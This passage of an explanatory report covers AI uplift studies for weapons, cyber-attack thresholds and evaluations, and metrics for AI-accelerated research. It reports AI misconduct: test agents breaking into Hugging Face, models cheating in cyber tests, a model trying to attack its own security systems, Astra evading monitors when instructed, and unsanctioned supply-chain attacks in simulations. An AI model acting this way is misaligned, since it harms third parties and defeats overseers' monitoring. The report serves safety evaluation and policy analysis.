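| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | Not confirmed |

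Chemical and radiological instruction received almost the same share of expert-level ratings, but only one of the two showed material uplift. High ratings for the model's teaching therefore did not reliably predict whether people produced better plans.

The estimated chance of delivery is also hard to interpret. It covers only plans made with the model, so it doesn't measure how much the model contributed. Gupta and colleagues set the threshold at the share of known plots in which attackers used a weapon or, for nuclear plans, the share of nuclear thefts in which nobody recovered the material. The threshold is therefore lowest where attackers have failed most often. At 23%, the radiological plans were well above their threshold, which is based on only three successes in 42 plots, but they would have fallen below the chemical threshold.

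The graders also disagreed about how likely the plans were to succeed. Technical experts gave the biological plans a 7% chance of delivering the weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while operational experts gave the same plans 25% and 19.6%. There is no ethical way to test which panel was closer. The table uses the lower estimate for each weapon.

The 10% rule is particularly insensitive when success is rare. Technical experts gave new biological plans written with the model a 7% chance of delivery, so the gain on that measure could not have reached ten percentage points even if plans written without the model had scored zero. A model that raised the estimated chance of delivery from 1% to 7% would have made success seven times as likely but still fallen below the threshold on that measure, although ratings of individual steps could still have revealed material uplift.

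### Why do the results differ?

Newer models probably explain part of the difference between RAND's result and the later ones. In Zhang and colleagues' study and Active Site's, however, participants used models of the same generation, and both comparison groups had the internet without AI tools. Neither model generation nor the baseline therefore explains the gap between those two studies.

Some of the gap comes from differences in what the studies measured. Zhang and colleagues scored individual problems, while Active Site's main measure required success at three difficult tasks. But even for a single typical laboratory task, Active Site estimated a ratio of 1.42, compared with about 3.4 for the computer-based problems.

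The kind of work probably explains most of the remaining gap. Someone answering a written question can copy a model's answer without understanding it and still be correct, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the advice and notice when something goes wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, likewise concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The distinction isn't perfect, though, since many of Active Site's participants failed at a step they could do on a computer.

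Skill at using the models may also affect results. Participants in Active Site's trial received only four hours of training in using AI, while some in Zhang and colleagues' study already had experience in writing prompts or evaluating models. Some people in Active Site's trial hardly used AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model identify what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

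Prior knowledge of biology could also change how much AI helps. The review suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than complete novices. OpenAI's early study similarly found larger gains for experts than for students, but those gains were not significant. Active Site found no sign that prior experience changed AI's effect on participants' success at growing cells, but all of its participants were near-beginners, so the trial was a poor test of whether experience matters.

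### What can a null result show?

Active Site had planned its trial around much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had much less statistical power, meaning a smaller chance of detecting a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing all three tasks, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

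So the trial did not show that AI had no effect. Whether it is reassuring depends on how large an effect would be dangerous. The trial's interval ends at 2.62, so for those people, models and tasks it is evidence against the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example of a worrying effect. It does not rule out a doubling, which could still matter if many people were trying. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

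Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing for this situation. Researchers decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as harmless, then check whether the data exclude anything larger. Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm. For the same reason, they advise researchers to publish results both with and without strict corrections for multiple comparisons, such as the one Amazon used.

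The Los Alamos researchers recommend almost the opposite, which is to observe a few people closely and record what happens at each stage. They think people vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for significance tests to make sense in uplift studies. Close observation is a good way to learn how a model helps or misleads someone, and Rodriguez and colleagues learned a lot from similar records. But a developer that wants to claim its model is safe needs an upper limit on the size of the effect, which observing ten people cannot provide.

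The meaning of a null result also depends on what was compared. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial from late 2026 that found no significant difference between a new model and a rival's open model, but such a comparison can't show whether either model helps more than the internet does.

### Reporting and repeating the trials

Readers often cannot judge these results because developers publish too little about their methods. In 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests in the reports they publish with their models. According to Gupta and colleagues, no model report met all of STREAM's criteria. They also cite RAND's work on the main difficulties of running human trials, which include recruiting suitable participants, making the tasks realistic and achieving enough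 statistical power. The conflicting totals in the Amazon and Los Alamos papers suggest that calculations need independent checking even when researchers publish their methods.

The models being tested also go out of date before a trial ends. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. A member of its team, writing for METR (2026), said that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of full-time work. A major biology benchmark costs about as much, and adding another model to a trial is easy once the participants are in place. The shortage of people who can organise such a trial is a bigger constraint than the cost.

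The same article proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests developers carry out for each release. It also calls for starting work on trials with teams of experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success at new research is harder to define.

With two trials a year, some results would arrive only after a model's release. If people can use the model only through its developer's own service, the developer could then tighten the safeguards. But a developer cannot recall published weights, so for a model released that way, the evidence would have to come before release.

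## What does uplift mean in cyber attack?

In the laboratory trials, people had to carry out the AI's advice themselves, and many of them failed. A model that can run programs and use a network can do much of a cyber attack itself, and the user may contribute only a goal. This is still uplift, because the user achieves something they couldn't have without the model, but the user's skill matters much less.

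Automation also increases the number of attacks one person can attempt. Suppose an expert can break into 40% of targets and has time to try ten a month, so four attacks succeed. A model that is exactly as good as the expert but works on 400 targets at once would break into 160. A trial that measured only success per attempt would show an uplift ratio of 1, because the rate is still 40%, even though the number of victims had risen fortyfold.

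A model can also do harm without a malicious user. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives this incident as a reason for stronger safeguards.

### Helping an attacker or replacing one

Cyber thresholds cover automation and scale as well as help to a person. In 2024, Google DeepMind had separate thresholds for help and automation. A model reached "cyber enablement level 1" if it could help an amateur carry out a sophisticated, severe attack, such as one that disrupts critical national infrastructure. It reached "cyber autonomy level 1" if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations.

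By April 2026, Google DeepMind had replaced the pair with a single "cyber uplift level 1". OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, whose definitions use two technical terms. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a software flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no fix exists.

| Threshold | Who does the work | Baseline | What the model can do |
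|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 2024, enablement | An amateur with the model | None stated | Make severe, sophisticated attacks possible |
| Google DeepMind 2024, autonomy | The model | None stated | Fully automate attacks on poorly defended organisations |
| Google DeepMind 2026, uplift | Not specified | No generative AI | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
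| OpenAI, High | Mainly the model | None stated | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model, with tools | None stated | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or attack such targets in new ways when given only a broad goal |

Google DeepMind's single level can cover both a model that helps an amateur and a model that works alone. But it applies only to "high impact" attacks, so it may leave out a model that automates thousands of small ones, which the old autonomy level was designed to cover. The single level is also harder to test. An evaluator can check whether a model automates an attack on a practice network, but estimating expected harm also requires assumptions about who would attack and how much damage they would do.

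OpenAI's definition of High for biology mentions a novice and the tools of 2021, but its cyber levels mention neither. The closest they come to a baseline is the phrase "existing bottlenecks" in the definition of High. Taken literally, this phrase would limit High to the first model that removed a given bottleneck, because the bottleneck would no longer exist when the next model arrived. OpenAI does not read it that way, and has continued to rate later models High.

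The required safeguards also reflect the model's more active role. Before OpenAI uses a model rated High in cybersecurity on a large scale inside the company, it requires protection against the model's own unwanted actions. Its High level for biological and chemical weapons has no such requirement.

### Anthropic restricts cyber ability without a threshold

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that might carry out sabotage, and automated research. A model that hacked on its own initiative might fall under the sabotage threshold, but only if the hacking could make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

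Even so, Anthropic restricted a model because of its cyber ability several months before OpenAI rated one Critical. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers with little human guidance. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected partners, who would use it to secure their own systems and widely used open-source software. Anthropic explained in a footnote to the system card that the Responsible Scaling Policy was not the reason it withheld the model from general release.

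The system card sorts cyber requests into three groups according to how often they are innocent:

- Prohibited uses, such as developing computer worms, are almost never innocent.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, have some innocent purposes but could cause significant harm.
- Other dual uses, such as looking for flaws, are frequently innocent.

Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview for all three groups but blocked none, because it had vetted the users. It planned to block the first group and, in most cases, the second for strong models on general release.

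In June, Anthropic released the most capable model it had trained, in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and blocked high-risk cyber work, while Claude Mythos 5 allowed such work but was available only to a few trusted partners. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 hands over to the weaker Opus 4.8 when its safety filters detect a forbidden cyber request.

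These restrictions may protect the public as well as a formal threshold would. They also allowed Anthropic to act without first deciding whether Mythos Preview met a definition. But the policy does not state a level of cyber ability at which Anthropic would have to restrict its next model, so outsiders have no published standard for judging a decision to release a model more widely.

### How do researchers measure cyber ability?

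Researchers test models on practice tasks, simulated networks and real software. The simplest practice tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a hidden string of text in a test system. Finding the string shows that the model got in, so a computer can mark the result.

Many of these challenges are now too easy for the strongest models. Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set, in all ten attempts at each. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag test for the same reason. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has harder tasks on which models' scores still differ. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that on AISI's expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, and GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, 52.4%.

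AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. This "time horizon" was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

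The exact rate is uncertain. AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task so that results are comparable over time, and says this understates what the models can do.

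A simulated network is a more realistic test, because the model has to link many steps across several computers. AISI has two, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". The first represents a company network and takes 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

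But these networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. Success shows that a model can carry out a long attack from inside a network when nobody is trying to stop it. AISI says its evidence does not establish how well the models would do against defended, real-world systems.

Tests on real software come closer to actual attacks. In some, the model has to build an exploit for a known flaw. In one test, Anthropic used flaws that its earlier Opus 4.6 model had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes depended on the same two flaws, though it still did better than the older models after Anthropic removed those flaws. The test version of Firefox also lacked some of its normal protections.

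In the most demanding tests, a model must find flaws that nobody has reported. Success is strong evidence of ability, because the model cannot have read the answer during training. The model's contribution is harder to measure, because people also find more flaws when they have more money and time. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, the research organisation Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview's improvement at building exploits to be real and large. Epoch AI was less sure about the model's improvement at finding flaws in practice, because the increase in reported flaws during Project Glasswing coincided with a surge in spending.

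Cheating can distort any of these scores. All five models in an AISI study sometimes took forbidden shortcuts in cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A shortcut can make a model look better at the intended task than it is, although finding one may take skill.

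### Tests without a human attacker

All these tests measure what a model can do alone, which is only one of the three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card reports a trial with PhD biologists for biological weapons. Its chapter on cyber attack covers benchmarks, simulated networks and work on real software, but does not compare people with and without the model. OpenAI also relied on benchmarks and expert-led tests to assess Astra, the first model it rated Critical. The experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says they could not give it ideas or influence the direction of its research.

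This makes sense for a threshold about automation, because if a model can complete an attack from a single instruction, a user with no skill can get the same result without intervening. The biology studies suggest that some users would intervene and do worse, but an attacker doesn't need to intervene.

Testing the model alone makes less sense for a threshold about uplift, because it cannot show how much time the model saves a skilled criminal group, or whether an amateur using it would choose suitable targets and know what to do after breaking in. A trial could give amateurs and professionals a practice network and compare their results with and without AI. It should be cheaper than Active Site's trial because it would need no laboratory or dangerous material. Researchers could measure the number of systems each person broke into as well as the success rate.

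OpenAI considers uplift when it designs safeguards. It assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that attackers need to cause any of three kinds of disaster: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, or a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system.

### Astra becomes OpenAI's first Critical model

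In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which specialises in programming and was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, High.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and advice from experts. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security rules.

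OpenAI had already paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had no part. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of these on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The most direct evidence came from tests on a widely used browser and operating system, both with strong protections. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and built a working exploit in 29 hours, but experts then noticed that the tested version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the exploit to the public release in another 12 hours. It also built a working exploit for the operating system within 12 hours.

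Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on several other tests, including two by Irregular, a company that evaluates the cyber abilities of AI models:

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attacks, at least once each | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
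| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Exploit software resembling parts of OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench | Analyse programs without seeing their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws, but OpenAI thinks the model may have remembered some of the flaws from its training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded with a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore made a new version with 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two zero-days. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test that starts from known flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

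It is debatable whether all this meets the definition of Critical, which requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems". The system card describes two such successes in OpenAI's own expert-led tests. Irregular used Astra to find zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI's and Irregular's results may differ partly because Irregular's tests ran without access to the public internet, and the testers may also have meant different things by "hardened".

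The published evidence therefore shows that Astra can break into some well-protected systems by itself, but whether it can break into "many" is a judgement. OpenAI was right to judge this cautiously, because treating a Critical model as High could leave important systems exposed, while the opposite mistake would restrict some legitimate users unnecessarily.

If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused parts of the work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. When it announced the Critical designation, it also said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

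### Safeguards and terms of release

OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards to prevent people from using the model for attacks and to prevent the model from attacking without permission. To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added separate systems that check conversations and can block answers. In a test with prompts designed to get past its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

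Four outside companies also tried to get past the full set of safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI itself found new ways to get help with exploits. The company says it has addressed these and is still testing the fixes.

OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning and behaviour to guard against unauthorised actions, and can stop a task that looks dangerous. The monitor doesn't approve each step in advance, so some harm could occur before it intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

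The evidence about Astra's conduct is mixed. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Later that month, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

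OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The public could use it for ordinary work and some defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security problems, but not for creating exploits. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work, and planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified defenders, who must add extra security to their accounts. It also said it was taking steps to restrict access by high-risk organisations and in high-risk countries.

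### Does the same ability help defenders more?

A defender who finds a flaw can repair it before anyone uses it, so a model's effect on security depends on how much it helps defenders as well as attackers. After the expert-led tests, OpenAI asked Astra to report on the flaws it had found and write repairs for them, and sent the findings to the software's makers. Google DeepMind cites automated defence as a reason not to require its highest security levels for models that reach its cyber threshold, even though states might want to steal them.

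An invented example shows why the balance could favor either attackers or defenders. Suppose a set of programs contains 100 serious flaws. Attackers find some of them, and defenders independently find and repair some before attackers can use them. The last column gives the number of flaws that attackers find and defenders have not yet repaired.

| Situation | Attackers find | Defenders repair first | Flaws attackers can use |
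|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 10% | 20% | 8 |
| Both sides find three times as many | 30% | 60% | 12 |
| The same, but users install only half the repairs | 30% | 30% | 21 |
| Defenders get the model early | 30% | 90% | 3 |

Giving both sides the same improvement makes things worse here, because defenders still miss 40% of the flaws and attackers now find many more of the ones they miss. A large enough head start for defenders makes everyone safer than before. The third row matters because finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the repair. Hospitals and factories can be slow to do so, since an update may mean stopping equipment they need.

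Restricted programmes such as Project Glasswing and Daybreak try to create this head start, but it may be short. In July 2026, AISI found that the best models with published weights had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was mostly six to ten months. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, attackers will be able to run a similar model on their own computers, where its developer cannot monitor them or withdraw access.

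Restrictions also slow down defenders outside these programmes. To find out whether a flaw is serious, a defender may need to build a harmless exploit that demonstrates it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such requests with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. A small organisation that cannot get verified therefore loses much of the model's value for defence, while a criminal who gets past the safeguards can still use the model's ability to build exploits.

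OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't account for this balance, because they describe only what a model can do to a target. A model could reach Critical even if releasing it to defenders would prevent more attacks than it caused. Google DeepMind's threshold could allow for defence, since repairs reduce the expected harm, but its evaluators would then have to estimate how quickly the rest of the world installs those repairs.

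## How is uplift in AI research defined and measured?

In AI research, the people who get the model's help work for the company that built it. The company wants them to work faster, so a large gain is a success for the product. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about biological weapons and lose little of value, but it has no reason to make a model refuse research requests from the developer's own staff.

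Uplift in AI research would cause harm indirectly, by bringing on other dangers before the safeguards against them are ready. For OpenAI, these dangers include losing control of the AI system itself. The thresholds therefore mostly describe how fast a company's work is progressing, usually compared with its own past pace.

### Six thresholds at three companies

The table uses the same versions of the safety frameworks as the earlier comparisons.

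| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The effect equals giving every researcher a very good "mid-career research engineer assistant" | The same researchers in 2024 | Security against theft |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a model generation's progress in a fifth of the time, for several months | Human researchers, or progress in 2024 | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
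| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates | Security level 3, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI | A human team at about the same total cost | Security level 4, and the same safety case |
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers | The staff, at up to five times the cost | Logging and analysis of all critical AI development, security research and outside review |
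| Anthropic, acceleration | The rate of progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | The expected rate, and the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much | The same as for substitution |

OpenAI's High level is the only one that describes help to individual people. It is hard to quantify because OpenAI doesn't estimate how much more a researcher achieves with a good assistant. For the Critical level, OpenAI gives the example of repeating the improvement from o1 to o3 in four weeks. It calls this a "lagging indicator" because a company can observe several months of such progress only afterwards. The "leading indicator" is the superhuman agent, which would give an earlier warning but is harder to define.

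Google DeepMind and Anthropic both distinguish between replacing researchers and speeding up progress, and either could happen first. People might keep directing the research while AI does the slowest parts, which could double the pace of progress even if no model could run a project alone. A model might also be able to replace the staff but cost several times as much, so the company might not use it that way. If it cost three times as much, it would meet Anthropic's condition on price but not Google DeepMind's.

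Google DeepMind says it may use its own rate of progress as evidence of whether a model has reached these levels. With weapons, outsiders may work harder than a developer's testers to get dangerous help from a model. But Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so what its own staff achieve is a reasonable guide to what the model can do.

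### What is a doubled rate of progress?

Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Its example starts with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as nine times the computing power:

3 × 3 = 9

A second year like this multiplies the result by nine again, so a company that fits both years of progress into one multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

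AI research assistants can improve the algorithms, but they do little in the short run to increase the supply of chips. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve by a factor of 81 / 3 = 27, which is three years of normal gains (3 × 3 × 3). So in Anthropic's example, research on efficiency has to go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast.

The required speedup in algorithmic research is lower if algorithms already contribute more to progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Suppose that efficiency normally improves sixfold a year while computing power triples. Normal progress is then 18-fold a year, and doubled progress is 18 × 18 = 324-fold. With computing power still tripling,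 efficiency has to improve 108-fold in a year, which is about 2.6 years of normal gains. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), similarly estimates that algorithmic research would have to go 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

OpenAI's Critical level is far more demanding. Making the same progress in a fifth of the time means progressing five times as fast. In Anthropic's original example, that would be a 59,049-fold increase in a year (9 to the fifth power). If computing power tripled as usual, the company would have to make nine years' worth of efficiency gains in that year.

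### Why doubling researchers' output need not double progress

Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so having twice as many ideas helps less if they can't run more experiments.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a simple model of this, which both Kwa and Tadepalli use in work discussed below:

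pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Labour here means the research work done by people and AI together. If labour doubles and research computing stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. To double the pace, labour has to increase by a factor of about 3.5. The table combines this model with Anthropic's example, in which half of normal progress comes from efficiency and half from computing power.

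| Increase in research labour | Pace of efficiency research | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 3.5 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 7.4 times | 3 times | 2 times (Anthropic's threshold) |
| 54 times | 9 times | 5 times (the rate in OpenAI's Critical level) |

These figures depend heavily on the exponents, which are assumed. But they show how researchers could honestly report getting several times as much done while their company's progress rises by only 50%.

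Cotra uses similar reasoning to estimate that doubling the pace initially requires four to nine times as much labour. Sustaining that pace requires more, because researchers use up the easy ideas faster and each new improvement takes more work than the last. Cotra therefore puts the figure for Anthropic in late 2026 at roughly ten, meaning that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. This is worth more than a team ten times as large, because large teams lose time to coordination.

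### The 2025 trial of programmers

The best-known controlled experiment in this area found that experienced programmers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR ran the experiment between February and June 2025 with programmers working on open-source software, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The programmers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster.

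The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. The programmers' mistake in estimating their own gains is more relevant today, because much of the later evidence consists of such estimates.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers. Programmers from the first study finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but neither result ruled out a slowdown. In February, METR (2026) said the data did not reliably show the effect of current tools. More programmers were refusing to join because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If the people and tasks that benefit most from AI are missing, the experiment will probably underestimate the benefit.

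METR thought AI was probably helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). METR (2026) has since looked into other methods, such as automatically analysing the transcripts of coding agents.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how fast people finish programming tasks. Estimating the pace of AI progress from that result would still require a model like Greenblatt's.

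### What can models do by themselves?

In November 2026, METR published a broad set of tests of abilities that matter for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They measured a time horizon like AISI's for cyber attack, but at a 50% success rate instead of 80%. This horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

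Models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers train models through trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, and a choice such as which research direction to pursue is harder to check. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its own data, where the three measures that showed progress accelerating were mostly about programming and mathematics.

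This unevenness limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a researcher spends half their time writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI made the coding instantaneous and did nothing for the rest, the researcher would work only twice as fast. Performance on the judgement tasks may therefore be a better indicator of future uplift than the time horizon, but METR's examples are too few to show how quickly models are improving at such tasks.

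### Surveys and lines of code

Developers often simply ask their staff how much AI helps. The answers have risen quickly:

| Who answered | When | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| 132 Anthropic engineers | Late 2025 | 50% more productive |
| Anthropic staff | March 2026 | Median of 4 times the output |
| Participants in a METR survey | 2026 | Median of 1.4 to 2 times the value, 3 times the speed |
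| Anthropic staff, informally | Autumn 2026 | About 12 times |

The first result comes from O'Reilly, the second from an analysis by Kwa and the last from Cotra. The questions differed, so the rows don't form a single trend. METR's (2026) survey asked about value as well as speed, because METR expected people to save the most time on less valuable work. METR used the same wording for all three dates, and participants put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

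In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research, relying partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

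Companies can also count what their staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with the analysis, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that AI has not helped with anything else. In a standard economic model, their total output then rises by the square root of eight:

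8^0.5 = 2.8

Output rises by much less than eight because the other half of the work hasn't changed.

This result barely depends on whether code can replace other research work, since the total gain is between about 2.7 and 3.1 either way. If code can't replace other work, people would soon have enough code and turn to other things. An eightfold rise would then mean that AI had made coding more than 20 times as fast, which would free a lot of time for the rest of the job. If code can replace most other work, people would code nearly all day, and a fourfold speed-up would be enough to explain the eightfold rise.

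The assumption about time matters more: the same formula would give 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time on code, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose, or code that nobody needed. After a rough correction for length, and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa gets 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which in Greenblatt's model would make software research about 1.7 times as fast if research computing stayed the same.

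### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

Anthropic's published judgements moved towards its threshold during 2026. In April, it wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that AI's effect was "well short" of a sustained doubling and was mostly on engineering execution, not research judgement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports later system-card estimates of at least 1.5 times and about 1.7 times.

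Anthropic's public risk report of August described the gain from AI as significant but still less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall gain might plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a gain of 1.97x. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

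METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

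Including other developers' models in the analysis lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where models are improving fastest.

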